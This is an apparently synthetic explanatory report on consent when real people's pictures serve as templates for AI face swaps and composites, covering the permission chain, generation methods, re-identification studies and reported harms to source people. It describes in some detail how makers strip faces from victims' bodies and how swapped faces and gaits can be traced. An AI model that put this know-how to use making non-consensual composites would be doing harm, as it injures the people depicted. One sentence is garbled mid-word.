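# Consent for real people's pictures reused as templates in AI image and video generation

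## What does it mean to reuse a person's picture as a template?

In template reuse, an AI tool makes a new picture or video from a photograph or clip of a real person, called the template. It keeps the body, pose, movement or setting and puts another real or invented face or identity on it. Face-swap apps do this, as do services that put a customer's selfie into a ready-made portrait, dance clip or film scene. The result is called a composite, and the person in the template is the source person. The uploader is the user who supplies a photo, usually of their own face, to combine with the template.

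A case from November 2026 has all these parts. An account on the social network X posted pictures in which the singer Miley Cyrus seemed to have gained a lot of weight within days. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, traced them to a paparazzi photograph of the writer and actress Lena Dunham in the picture agency Shutterstock's collection. Someone had replaced Dunham's face with Cyrus's. Harrison Dupré writes that such fakes can be convincing because they keep much of the real photograph. Dunham is the source person, Cyrus is the person whose face appears, and whoever made the fake is the uploader.

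In this report, "source person" always means the person who stood in front of the camera for the picture being reused, because starting with that person makes questions of consent clearer. Engineers use "source" the other way round. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, calls the inserted face the "source" and the picture that receives it the "target". The target keeps its own pose, expression, lighting and background. In these terms, Dunham's photograph is the target.

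According to 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind*, there are "at least two people in every deepfake", one whose face the maker borrows and one whose face the maker erases. In sexual deepfakes the erased person is almost always a porn worker, yet news coverage treats the person whose face appears as the sole victim. In a May 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Jessica Klein likewise found that people have discussed and studied the effects on those whose bodies appear less often than the effects on those whose faces do. One former performer, whom Klein calls Jennifer, found a stranger's face on a video she had made about ten years earlier and told Klein that nobody ever asks whose body it is.

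The 404 Media count of "at least two people" applies to composites built on a template, which are the subject here. But Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that much recent material puts a real face on a body that an AI model has generated. Such a body doesn't come from any one person's picture, although many people's pictures were probably used to train the model.

### Input use and training use

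Reusing a person's picture as a template means giving it to a finished model as an input to guide one output. In training, by contrast, a developer uses the picture, usually with millions of others, to build or change a model.

Permission to train a model on a picture works differently from permission to use the picture as an input. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Sony AI, describes consent to training as a yes-or-no choice. Once rights holders have agreed, they have no direct means to control how, where or for how long anyone uses the model. When a user supplies an input, a system could still check each request against conditions the rights holder has set. The paper also describes a later stage, dissemination, when the user shares the output and further limits can apply.

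It can also be easier for a person to discover that their picture was reused as a template than that it was used to train a model. Jennifer recognised her video by its garish background. Performers who suspect that a developer trained a model on their films have no comparable evidence. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told Klein that these models are "a black box", though he thinks it reasonable to assume that they were trained on online pornography.

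The same picture can be used both to train a generator and as a template, sometimes at the same company. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, describes an image generator that the picture agency Getty Images built with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained only on Getty's library. Customers can also customise elements of a licensed picture or upload their own photos as references. A photographic model who agreed to let her picture help build the generator has not thereby agreed to let customers alter the picture itself. A picture uploaded as a reference may also be used to develop the technology. Older terms for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), gave the company the right to use anything users uploaded for this purpose.

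Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to the first use of their data in training but cannot meaningfully agree to the many outputs that might follow. They call this the "consent gap". The gap is narrower for a template, because the body, pose and setting are known in advance and a tool maker could show them to the source person. But she cannot know whose face will appear on her body, what caption will go with it or where the result will end up.

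Template reuse also differs from copying a known face. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, gave them AI voices and redrew their lips so that they appeared to read political scripts. The deception depended on keeping the influencers' own faces. These videos are digital replicas, computer-made likenesses of real people that can appear to do things those people never did. The altered Dunham photograph is likewise a digital replica of Cyrus, but it also contains a person most viewers will never identify.

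### Ana and Ben

In a fictional example, Ana poses for a photographer who sells stock pictures, and she signs a model release. The photographer places the picture with an agency, which licenses it to customers. One customer, a phone app maker, turns it into a template. Ben uploads a selfie, the app puts his face on Ana's body, and he publishes the composite.

Two contracts largely determine how Ana's picture can be used. Ana signs a model release, which permits uses of her likeness, and the agency grants a customer a stock licence to use the picture. Wolff traces this pairing to the 1980s and 1990s, when commercial photographers began to hire models, obtain broad releases from them and produce pictures specifically for licensing. Once the model had agreed, the agency could license one picture many times for purposes that nobody had named at the shoot.

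Copyright covers the photograph as a work and usually belongs first to the photographer, so an app maker can hold a valid copyright licence for a picture even if the person in it never agreed to any use of it.

Ana may also have rights that don't depend on a contract. The right of publicity, found mainly in US state law, lets people control commercial use of their identity. Goodyear (2026) traces it to the late nineteenth century, when portable cameras and mass media spread people's pictures without permission and the law offered no remedy. It was meant to protect both people's dignity and their economic interests. The portrait right, which exists in Chinese and many European laws, lets people control pictures in which others can recognise them. Both rights are harder to invoke once Ana's face is no longer in the picture.

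### The consent chain

Permission has to pass from Ana to Ben through several parties, each of which needs permission from the one before. This series of permissions is the consent chain.

1. The source person, Ana, needs nobody's permission to appear. Every later use of her likeness depends on hers.
2. The photographer needs a release from Ana that covers the uses the photographer means to sell.
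3. The agency or platform needs a contract with the photographer that lets it license the picture, and it needs assurance that Ana's release exists and reaches far enough.
4. The tool maker needs a licence from the agency that covers altering the picture, putting other people's faces on it and offering it to the public as a template.
5. The uploader, Ben, needs the tool maker's permission to publish the composite, and that permission is worth only as much as the tool maker's own.
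6. The audience needs no permission to look. Someone who reposts the composite, or uses it as a new template, needs permission from Ben and, through him, from everyone above.

In principle, nobody along the chain can pass on more rights than they received, but the parties can change. Hutiri and colleagues note that one work can have many rights holders, and that rights can lapse or pass to someone else by sale or after a death, so the app maker may be dealing with an agency that has never met Ana.

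A shorter chain of permission covers the face Ben uploads. If it is his own, the app maker needs his permission to process it, store it or train on it. If it belongs to a friend or a former partner, Ben needs that person's permission before he uploads it. The old DALL·E terms had separate rules against uploading images of people without their consent and uploading images without the appropriate usage rights. For a time, OpenAI also barred uploads of all realistic faces, including the user's own.

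Rules of this kind leave the checking to the user. *CanvasComposer* (2025), which presents a research tool for assembling group photos from reference pictures, similarly encourages users to work with reference images obtained with consent. Ben can confirm his own consent for his selfie, but he can't confirm consent for Ana, whose name he doesn't know and whose release he has never seen.

### Where permission can fail

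Sometimes permission is missing because nobody asked for it. Ana's photographer may not have asked her to sign a release, or the app maker may have copied her picture from a website instead of licensing it. Wolff warns that pictures scraped from the internet may lack the necessary releases, whereas commercial pictures in agency libraries have them. Ben may also have uploaded a colleague's photo without telling the colleague.

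Permission that is too narrow is harder to spot, because real documents exist at every step. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) uses "scope" to mean the purpose, channel, duration and form of use that a person has permitted. Ren describes the typical failure as treating permission for one use as permission for another. Ana may have agreed to appear in advertisements as herself. The agency's licence may allow cropping and retouching but not replacing the face. The app maker may allow Ben to share the composite with friends, but he may use it to sell something.

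A permission can cover one combination and exclude another. Hutiri and colleagues give an example from music, based on a pilot scheme by the singer Grimes, in which users may put her voice on their own songs but not on someone else's. A release for templates could set a similar limit, such as allowing uploaders to add only their own faces.

Old contracts raise the opposite difficulty because their wording can cover far more than the signer had in mind. Silverstein told Klein that adult performers' contracts from before AI might let the publisher use the content with any technology then existing or later discovered. That seemed harmless when the next technology was the DVD, which changed how a film reached viewers but not its content. One of the main disputes about consent in this field is whether such a clause should cover putting a new face on the performer's body.

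Permission can also end. Ren describes revocation as the power to narrow or withdraw permission "with defined effect", and says the corresponding failure is to treat past consent as permanent. Hutiri and colleagues also want rights holders to be able to revoke consent or grant it for a limited time. Suppose Ana's contract allows her to withdraw. The agency can take down her picture, but the template is still on the app maker's server and Ben's composite is still online. Unless each party has to notify the next, her withdrawal affects only the agency's copy. Ben faces the same problem if he asks the app maker to delete his selfie after others have copied the composite.

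Better record-keeping solves only part of this. A provenance record is data attached or linked to a file that shows where the file came from and what someone did to it. Ren argues that such a record can be complete even when the use is unauthorised. For example, a record could accurately show that the app maker built Ben's composite from an agency photograph, even if Ana never agreed to that use. Ren presents these controls as a design hypothesis, not a tested standard, but the distinction between origin and permission does not depend on the rest of the framework.

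### Variants

Ana's case, licensed stock, has the most paperwork, and the doubt is usually about which uses the documents cover. Pictures scraped from social media normally come with no release. A creator with nearly 500,000 followers told Fortune (2024) that people had pointed out a clip that "looks just like your video, but it's not your face". Hill (2026) reports in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that the two platforms have begun to remove AI influencers that appear to use Black women's content without consent.

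When the template comes from an adult film, the performer agreed to one production, and the uploader often supplies someone else's face. *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED investigation, describes apps whose hidden menus held dozens of pornographic "templates" for use with uploaded pictures of people. In such menus, a "template" is a ready-made scene that doesn't necessarily use footage of a real performer.

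Paid digital doubles are made by agreement with the performer and keep the performer's face, so they are closer to digital replicas than to composites. Some adult actors have signed with sites that run AI versions of them for paying fans, partly to have a contract that protects their likeness. One of them told Klein in September 2025 that her contract with Spicey AI meant she owned her AI double. The site shut down several months later.

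## How do the tools use the picture, and how much of the person stays in the result?

How much of Ana stays in Ben's composite depends on what the app takes from her picture. One tool may give the model the whole photograph and change only the face, while another may reduce the photograph to a stick figure before generating anything. A product can also combine several methods.

### Face swapping, image-to-image generation and inpainting

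A face-swapping model redraws the face in the template. *DFREC* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers train the model to balance likeness to the inserted face against the expression, pose and lighting of the original face. In the result, Ben's face has Ana's smile. The model changes little outside the face, so Ana's neck, hands, tattoos, clothes and room stay as the photographer recorded them.

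Image-to-image generation can alter the whole frame. It usually relies on a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing random noise in small steps. The tool converts Ana's picture into a compact numerical form, called a latent, adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise under the guidance of a text prompt or other input. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026), in *StablePrivacy*, give the standard formula for the noisy version:

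x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the latent of Ana's picture and ε is random noise. The number ᾱ_t lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise increases. A tool's strength setting determines how much noise it adds at the start. At low strength the model mostly retouches the picture, so Ana's body, clothes and even her face can stay in the result. At high strength only a rough layout may remain, and the model generates the rest.

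The noise setting doesn't cleanly separate a person from her pose. Bharadwaj and colleagues, building a tool to anonymise video, found that low noise alone failed to protect privacy. So they generate the new person from a copy with a noise strength of 0.9 and borrow structure from a second copy at 0.3. They acknowledge that the second copy also carries over the type and colour of the clothing.

Inpainting restricts the change to a masked area. At each step, the software combines new content inside the mask with the original outside it. A mask over Ana's face leaves her body unchanged, while a mask over her whole body leaves the room, the light and her outline, which can affect what the model generates. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) blanked out everyone in their videos and prompted a model to fill the gaps with people of another gender, age and build.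 The new people often kept the apparent gender of the originals, because the mask still showed the shape of the body.

### Pose, depth and reference images

With pose conditioning, software finds the joints in the template and draws them as a skeleton, which guides the generator. The skeleton leaves out skin, tattoos, clothing and the room, but it keeps the distances between joints, so it carries some information about Ana's proportions. A depth map, which records how far each visible point is from the camera, also keeps the outline of her body and clothes and the layout of the room.

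Some tools use a three-dimensional body model instead of a skeleton. *Wan-Animate* (2025), a video system from Alibaba, uses skeletons, partly because renderings of a body model contain the person's shape. Even with skeletons, build can change in the result. *EMOSH* (2026) measures how closely the build in a generated video matches the build in the reference picture, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Wan-Animate scored 0.356 and EMOSH scored 0.448, or 0.397 without its step for separating shape from movement. A low score shows that Ben's build has changed, but doesn't establish that he has acquired Ana's.

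A reference-image adapter transfers a picture's appearance instead of its geometry. It encodes the picture as a set of features that the generator can use when making a new image. A tool would normally use Ben's selfie this way. If it uses Ana's picture as the reference, her hair, clothes and possibly her face can reappear in a new pose and a new room.

### Motion transfer

Motion transfer takes movement from a driving video, which serves as the template. Wan-Animate extracts a skeleton from each frame and crops the face to capture the expression. If Ana is in the driving video and Ben is in a photo, animation mode makes Ben move as Ana did and keeps the background of his photo. Replacement mode puts Ben in Ana's place in her video and adjusts the lighting on him to match her room.

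The face crops are real pictures of Ana. Wan-Animate's developers use face crops because a simplified map of facial points loses detail. During training, they compress and distort the crops to make the model less likely to copy a person's identity. *IM-Animation* (2026), which encodes movement differently, acknowledges that its expression features may not be entirely independent of the original person's identity.

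Newer systems take in more of the original video because skeletons miss subtle expressions and hand movements, and masks fail when people overlap. *MoCha* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the whole source video plus a mask for a single frame, and *ReXMo* (Wei and Li, 2026) also uses the full driving video. The drawback is that Ana's entire appearance enters the model, which then has to discard it.

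An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that blanking out the people in a video before generation can make a difference. On 49 museum clips, matching software picked the right clip for 12.2% of its queries when the researchers had done this, compared with 23.3% when they gave the model the raw video and 29.4% for the original footage. They used a different system, so the numbers do not transfer directly to MoCha or ReXMo.

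*Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026) describes attackers who combine portraits of a victim with movement from a driving video, which may show someone with no connection to the victim. For example, an attacker could use a clip of Ana dancing to make a fake video of someone she has never met.

### Virtual try-on

Virtual try-on puts a garment on a person in a picture. A typical system replaces the clothing area and fits the new garment using a map of the person's body parts and pose. The face, visible skin, body and room usually stay in the result. If Ben uploads a full-length photo of himself, the body in the result is his. If a shop uses one photograph of Ana to show many garments, she is the source person, and she remains recognisable unless the shop also replaces her face.

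### What survives each method

The table lists the methods roughly by how much of the person they keep, from almost everything but the face to only the pose. This order is based on the data each method uses, and a particular product may keep more or less.

| Method | What enters from the source person | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | The whole picture or video | Skin, body shape, tattoos, clothing, room, gesture and expression; gait in video; traces of the face |
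| Virtual try-on with a new face | The picture, apart from masked areas | Visible skin and tattoos, body shape, pose and room |
| Image-to-image at low strength | The whole picture with some noise | Skin colour, body shape, clothing, pose and room; tattoos may blur or change |
| Replacement from a full video | The whole video | Gesture, expression, gait, room and lighting; possible traces of appearance |
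| Whole-body inpainting | The surroundings and the person's outline | Room, lighting, pose and approximate body shape; gait in video |
| Reference-image adapter | Encoded appearance | Hair, clothing, colouring and possibly the face, without the pose or room |
| Motion transfer to a new background | Skeletons and often face crops | Gesture, expression and gait |
| Depth map or 3D body model | Geometry | Body shape and pose; a full depth map also keeps the room's layout |
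| Pose skeleton | Joint positions | Pose and some body proportions; gait in video |

### Recovering the original face

A face swap can leave traces of the face it replaces. *FaceTracer* (2024) describes the result as a hybrid of two identities, dominated by the inserted one. *IDRetracor* (2024) argues that current methods inevitably retain some information about the original face.

Yu and colleagues tried to reconstruct that face. Their system separates the inserted face from the rest of the image, masks it, and uses the surroundings and the remaining identity features to predict what was underneath. They measured success with face-recognition software that gives identical faces a similarity score of 1. On about 9,000 test portraits from the CelebaMegaFS dataset, made with three swapping methods, the swapped faces scored 0.23 to 0.32 against the originals, and the reconstructions scored 0.70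 to 0.76. On another dataset, FFHQ-E4S, where no one appeared in both the training and test images, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.59.

These scores measure resemblance, not how often an investigator could name the person. Yu and colleagues report "recovery accuracy" of 98% to 100%, but that figure measures whether the system can tell swapped faces from real ones. When they trained the system on one swapping method and tested it on another, similarity fell as low as 0.45. The system also struggles when someone has cut out one face and pasted it over another, because the pasted face contains nothing of the one it covers.

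*PerFace* (2025) notes that people may think an original picture and its face-swapped version show the same person even when a recognition model classifies them as different people.

Research on protection has often focused on the person who supplies the face. *NullSwap* (2025) alters photos before anyone can use them for this purpose, and calls the people in those photos "the real victims", in contrast to the pictures that receive the face. Ben could use such a tool to protect his selfie, but it would not help Ana.

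### Recognition by body and gait

If Ana's body is enough to identify her, nobody needs to reconstruct her face. Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a collection of videos of people. They took images of each person from the first 40% of the original clip and had several kinds of software search for the same person in the last 40% of the altered clips. For gait, they compared the two halves instead. A random guess would succeed about 2% of the time.

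One of the tools the researchers compared replaces only the face. Two others regenerate the whole person. One is the researchers' own, and the other is *ReGenHuman* (2026), which reuses the original pose. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the top match was correct.

| Version of the clip | General appearance | Appearance, ignoring clothes | Face | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 83.0 |
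| New face only | 97.5 | 95.2 | 22.4 | 76.6 |
| *ReGenHuman* | 63.8 | 80.8 | 26.3 | 70.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 24.5 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 42.6 |

Replacing the face prevented most face matching but left body matching about the same. The rise from 95.0% to 97.5% is too small to mean much with 50 clips. Gait remained the hardest trait to remove because a tool that preserves movement also preserves the identifying information in it. Similarly, Bharadwaj and colleagues' method halved successful gait matching but did not eliminate it.

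The test made matching easier for the software because both halves of each clip show the same person on the same occasion, and there were only 50 candidates. On the museum clips, which Chen and colleagues recorded with camera glasses, appearance matching succeeded only 29.4% of the time even on the original footage, and the rate was the same after face replacement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a face swap adds little protection against someone who already has Ana's original clip, but much weaker evidence about how easily she could be found among strangers.

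Tests of recognition at a distance give a better idea of that harder task. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports that the FarSight system correctly verified 55.4% of people from body shape, up from 19.3% for its previous version, at a setting that wrongly accepts 0.1% of non-matching pairs. That setting would produce about 100 false matches in a search of 100,000 people. Faces were visible in the test images, which may have helped. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that four body-recognition networks became less accurate when researchers obscured the face. *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) identifies changes of clothing as another major difficulty. A composite that keeps Ana's clothes removes that difficulty for anyone comparing it with her original picture.

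Movement can identify people even without a visible body. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) used NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of actions in which each person appears only as moving three-dimensional joints. Software identified the right person out of 40 in 75.4% of test clips, compared with 2.5% by chance. After they altered the movements to hide identity, their strongest attack still identified the right person 49.3% of the time. They also cite earlier work that identified 55,541 virtual-reality users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement.

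The adversary in the 40-person test had labelled recordings of every candidate. Someone with one short clip of Ana and no list of suspects would do worse. Two-dimensional skeletons estimated from ordinary video may also contain less information than the joint positions in the dataset. But *An Identity-Preserved Framework for Human Motion Transfer* (2022) found that gait-recognition software could also identify people from movements other than walking, including dance. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) found that video models can learn individual movement from silhouettes and skeletons, although they tend to rely on appearance when it is available.

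### Identifying the person who drives an avatar

When an avatar copies someone's facial movements, those movements may reveal who is driving it. Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveil the Mask* with a benchmark where the task is to decide whether the same person drove two avatars, which may look different. The training data contains 89,133 samples from 201 drivers and 111 avatar identities.

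They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the system gives a random matching pair a higher score than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Their system reached 0.901 on avatars from the generators used for its training data, but only 0.637 on avatars from other generators. A video method from *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) scored 0.844 and 0.520 on the same two tests.

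A platform that knows which generator made a video might therefore use facial movement as one clue to the driver's identity. If the generator is unknown, the method is too weak to prove that a particular composite came from Ana's performance.

### Did the people in the research datasets agree?

Developers also need pictures of people to build and test these methods, and those people may be different from the source person in any later composite.

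Descriptions of try-on datasets cover pictures and garments in more detail than permission. *Image-Based Virtual Try-On* (2023), a survey, compares the common collections by properties such as clothing images, body-part labels, resolution and size, none of which shows whether the people pictured agreed to the use. *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026) draws partly on public online images and partly on an existing dataset restricted to academic or personal use. It supports takedown requests, which require the people pictured to object after the fact. The people who rated its generated images, by contrast, were informed about the study and could withdraw.

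Pose and motion research has the same gap. Wei and Li started with human videos collected from the web, and took some of their roughly 30,000 face clips from YouTube. *Beyond Skeletons* (2026) describes its training data as coming from "publicly available sources", with identities anonymised or obscured. Neither description shows that the people pictured consented. Xu and colleagues relied less on real footage, rendering 60,000 of their 100,000 training videos with a game engine. The rest included altered film images and real videos from public datasets.

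Chen and colleagues obtained informed consent from the participants in their museum recordings. They put up signs to notify other visitors, which is weaker than getting their consent.

The consent problem is older than current generators. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recounts how the creators of Duke MTMC, a dataset for tracking people across cameras, withdrew it in 2019 after criticism that they had filmed people without notice or consent. The paper also says that people who agree to join a dataset don't necessarily agree to every use of it. *Large image datasets* (2020) criticises researchers for treating Creative Commons licences, which permit copying of a work, as a way around informed consent.

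### What this means for rules based on recognisability

A rule that protects Ana only if she is recognisable has to specify who must recognise her and what they may compare the result with. A stranger may see only Ben, but Ana's sister may recognise the tattoo or the sofa, and software may match the body to Ana's original picture in an agency's library. Under any legal test of publicity or portrait rights, checking only the face would miss most of what a face swap keeps from her picture.

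Such a rule would also depend on technical choices that Ana doesn't control. If the app maker raises the strength setting or masks her whole body, she may no longer be recognisable, even though the app started from her picture and copied her pose. Whether she is recognisable can also change later. FarSight improved from 19.3% to 55.4% between two versions of the same system, so a composite that seems anonymous when Ben publishes it may not stay anonymous.

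Recognition evidence can also support the wrong person's claim, because body and movement matching produce false matches and two models may share a build, a pose or a style of dress. A provenance record that names the template would be better evidence than a guess from someone's body. Without such a record, the rule would help Ana most when the composite keeps a distinctive mark or room, and very little when it keeps only her pose.

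## What has happened to people whose bodies were reused?

Most of the evidence about people whose bodies were reused comes from journalists, lawyers and people who happened to find a composite of themselves. It over-represents cases in which someone recognised a tattoo, a room or a voice.

### AI influencers with real women's bodies

In April 2024, 404 Media's *'AI Instagram Influencers' Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women's Bodies* described a new way to sell subscriptions to adult sites. People who ran Instagram accounts for invented women downloaded short videos of real models and sex workers, replaced the real women's faces with the invented woman's, and posted the results as advertising. One account with 94,000 followers posted an Australian model's video two days after she published it. The same face appeared on several different women's bodies across the posts.

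Makers use real footage to make an invented person more believable. One YouTube tutorial with 340,000 views used videos from a woman with just over 2,000 followers as its demonstration. The source person doesn't have to be famous, and obscurity helps the maker because few viewers will have seen the original.

In November 2024, 404 Media and WIRED published a larger investigation, *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*. Reporters reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts, along with money-making guides and Discord channels where makers traded tips. About 900 of the accounts came from a list that Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety initiative at Cornell Tech, compiled after coming across one by chance. He believed he could easily have found 900 more if Instagram hadn't restricted the account he was using to search.

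The figure of 1,000 counts AI influencer accounts, not face swaps. Many of the accounts used stolen photographs and videos, but AI influencers also post pictures that a model has generated from scratch. The list is also not a random sample of Instagram, so it does not show what share of the platform these accounts make up. A reader who tipped off 404 Media before the first report had noticed that looking at a few such accounts made Instagram recommend many more, and someone searching this way can collect hundreds even if they are a small share of the platform.

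Judging by the comments 404 Media saw under the altered videos in April, viewers either didn't know the videos were fake or didn't care. Instagram's owner, Meta, deleted the accounts the reporter sent it and pointed to its plan to start labelling AI-generated content that May. Viewers might learn from such a label that AI had made or altered the video, but not that the body belonged to a woman who had never agreed to its use.

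Elaina St James, who makes adult content and promotes it on Instagram, told 404 Media that she used to get between one and five million views a month there, but had been getting under a million for the past ten months, and sometimes fewer than 500,000. She thought competition from AI accounts was probably one reason and accepted that changes to Instagram's algorithm might be another. Her figures don't establish why her reach fell or how much income she lost as a result. Competition from these accounts could also hurt creators whose videos haven't been copied.

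### Adult performers

When Jennifer, the former performer introduced earlier, took a research job at a nonprofit in 2023, she ran her new professional headshot through a face-recognition program to see whether it would bring up her old films. It brought up some of them, along with one that now had someone else's face. She told MIT Technology Review that the cheekbones, brow and chin were still partly hers. One search can't show how often face recognition picks up the traces of a face left by a swap, but it does show that this can happen outside a laboratory.

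Silverstein, the adult-industry lawyer, says "numerous clients" have come to him about such composites since he opened his practice in 2006. The first client had searched online for a film star's name and found one of her own scenes with the star's face on it. Devoted fans often notice before the performer does, because they know her tattoos, scars and birthmarks.

Jennifer also described a harm particular to people whose bodies are reused. She said it was terrible to know that "you are part of somebody else's abuse". Whoever made the video had used her body to humiliate another woman, and she could do nothing to stop it.

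### A video with only the face changed

People's bodies are also reused in non-sexual material. Paige Davis, who makes Instagram videos for a living, said in Tom's Guide's *Digital body snatchers* that a friend and a follower had sent her a video with her voice, outfit, seatbelt and background, but another woman's face.

Davis asked her followers to report the video, and thousands did. Within 48 hours, they had all received notices that it didn't break the platform's rules. The platform removed it some days later, then put it back after two more days. An intellectual property claim finally worked. It involved a 20-minute form that required government identification, timestamps from the video and formal legal language.

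Davis could make that claim because the video was her own work. Ana, who only posed for her picture, would have to persuade the photographer or the agency to act for her.

### The Arizona lawsuit

In January 2026, three women in their twenties sued in Maricopa County, Arizona, over pictures taken from their Instagram accounts. Their *Complaint and Petition for Damages* names three men and four businesses. CreatorCore runs an image and video generator, FAL hosts the underlying AI models, Phyziro processes payments, and AI ModelForge sells courses on making money from AI influencers. The women also sued up to 50 people and businesses they could not yet identify.

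Three Arizona women allege in a lawsuit that a group of men used their pictures to generate convincing copies of them, sold sexual images of the copies on a subscription site and taught thousands of customers to do the same to other women. According to The Independent's *Arizona women sue AI startup coach*, they also accuse the men of basing sexualised chatbots on them. The women say the men chose people whose followings were substantial, but not so large that they would be likely to find out. The three learned of the copies in July 2025, when people who knew them recognised them in viral posts. One video had more than 16 million views.

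CreatorCore's terms prohibited content showing real people without their consent, but the women allege that its owners taught customers to ignore this rule. They also say that the payment company Stripe refused to keep serving CreatorCore while it offered sexual images of unsuspecting women, and that more than ten other processors turned it down. CreatorCore allegedly shut down until Phyziro accepted it as a customer. If these claims are true, payment companies had more effect on the service than its own consent rule did.

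The women's claims include negligence and violation of Arizona's revenge porn law, which lawmakers extended to realistic fakes in 2023. The women also argue that FAL's models are dangerously defective products because they lack safeguards against making sexual images of real women. The defendants had not yet responded when Axios published *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* in March 2026. The women's lawyers said they would have to prove an intent to harass or harm.

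This case differs from the others because the women's faces remained recognisable, so a victory for the three women would not settle whether someone like Ana has a claim once her face has been removed. The AI influencers were digital replicas of the women, and the alleged methods included both training use and input use. CreatorCore sold small model add-ons, known as LoRAs, that reproduced particular women. One instructional video allegedly combined the copy of one plaintiff with a photograph from her Instagram page.

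### Kinds of harm

The harms to source people vary in how much they depend on someone recognising the person, and lost income doesn't depend on it at all. *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that's costing creators millions* (Sternlicht, 2024) describes how an impostor reposted pictures of Ashley Suarez, the creator with nearly 500,000 followers mentioned earlier, with a different face, took gifts from fans and made money from pornography. The people who paid didn't need to know that Suarez existed. Another impostor used a second creator's material to gain 210,000 followers, about half as many as that creator had attracted over several years.

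Suarez hired a company called Takedowns.AI to remove the copies. She and her family paid it $2,000 to $3,000 a month and went into debt before agreeing on a discounted rate. Kunal Anand, who runs the company, told Sternlicht that many creators are "losing millions", but his company sells protection against the practice, and the article gives no earnings records to support the figure.

Reuse can put people who have never made sexual material into a sexual context. Suarez had posted pictures of dresses and hairstyles, and the impostor used them to build an audience for pornography. Adult performers have chosen to appear naked, but 404 Media points out that they also choose carefully who sees their bodies. Octavia Red told MIT Technology Review that she was sure there were deepfakes of her doing things she refuses to do on camera. She meant videos that present her as herself, but someone could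 also put her body in such a scene under another person's face.

False association occurs when a composite connects the source person with an identity, product or clashe has nothing to do with. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* describes accounts aimed at increasingly specific fetishes, including some for AI-generated women with amputated limbs. If one of these accounts uses a real woman's video as a template, viewers will think her body belongs to someone with a disability she doesn't have. The altered paparazzi photograph that Harrison Dupré describes was captioned with a question about how the singer's body had changed so fast, which presented the source person's ordinary appearance as shocking.

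Being associated with a deepfake can be more dangerous for people when it keeps their face. Tanya Tate, an adult performer, met a fan online who had sent $20,000 to a scammer who used a deepfake of her. Other men who had lost money the same way blamed her and posted false statements about her.

Employers and relatives can also identify the person whose body was reused. A search using Jennifer's headshot found her altered video, and an employer could have run the same search. People recognised Suarez's pictures because she had taken most of them in her parents' home. Neither woman reported losing a job over a composite, so the evidence shows that people can be identified this way, but not how often it leads to job loss.

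A person may recognise her own body in a generated picture but be unable to prove that it is hers. When Silverstein asks clients how they know, some tell him that it just looks like their body. An editor can remove a birthmark or change the size of a body part, removing evidence a lawyer would need. Reporting copies can be difficult even for a company acting for a known creator. Instagram twice told Takedowns.AI that it wasn't clear the company had authority to report the copies of Suarez's pictures, although the company had followed Instagram's instructions after the first refusal.

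One solution is to register the original video before anyone reuses it. Reba Rocket of Takedown Piracy, a copyright enforcement company, says the company reduces each client's video to tens of thousands of visual data points, which can still identify the video after someone has replaced the face. This helps performers who control their own films. Ana would need the agency to do it for her.

Many of these harms also cause distress. Suarez deleted her social media accounts and started seeing a therapist. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) uses the term "embodied harms" for physical and psychological effects of deepfakes, such as a distorted view of one's own body.

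### When nobody recognises the source person

Suppose Ben puts his face on Ana's body in a pornographic picture, nobody recognises her, and she never finds out. She isn't embarrassed, and perhaps she loses no income. Has anyone wronged her?

Someone who thinks of a picture of a body as information about a person may answer no, because a picture that nobody can connect to Ana reveals nothing about her. Real Life's *Body Doubles* criticises this view for treating the body like a password or Social Security number instead of as part of the self.

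The philosopher Benn argues for the opposite answer in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*. She first distinguishes consent to an act from consent to a picture of it. If someone secretly films a couple having sex in a rented flat, the couple have consented to the sex but not to the film. Making a sexual image of a person therefore requires its own consent.

Benn then argues that a photograph is *of* someone because the camera recorded their body, a link she calls a "material connection". The person need not be recognisable, because a blurred photograph of Ana from the neck down is still a photograph of Ana. Being recognisable is also not enough, which Benn shows with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, but it has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so it hasn't depicted him.

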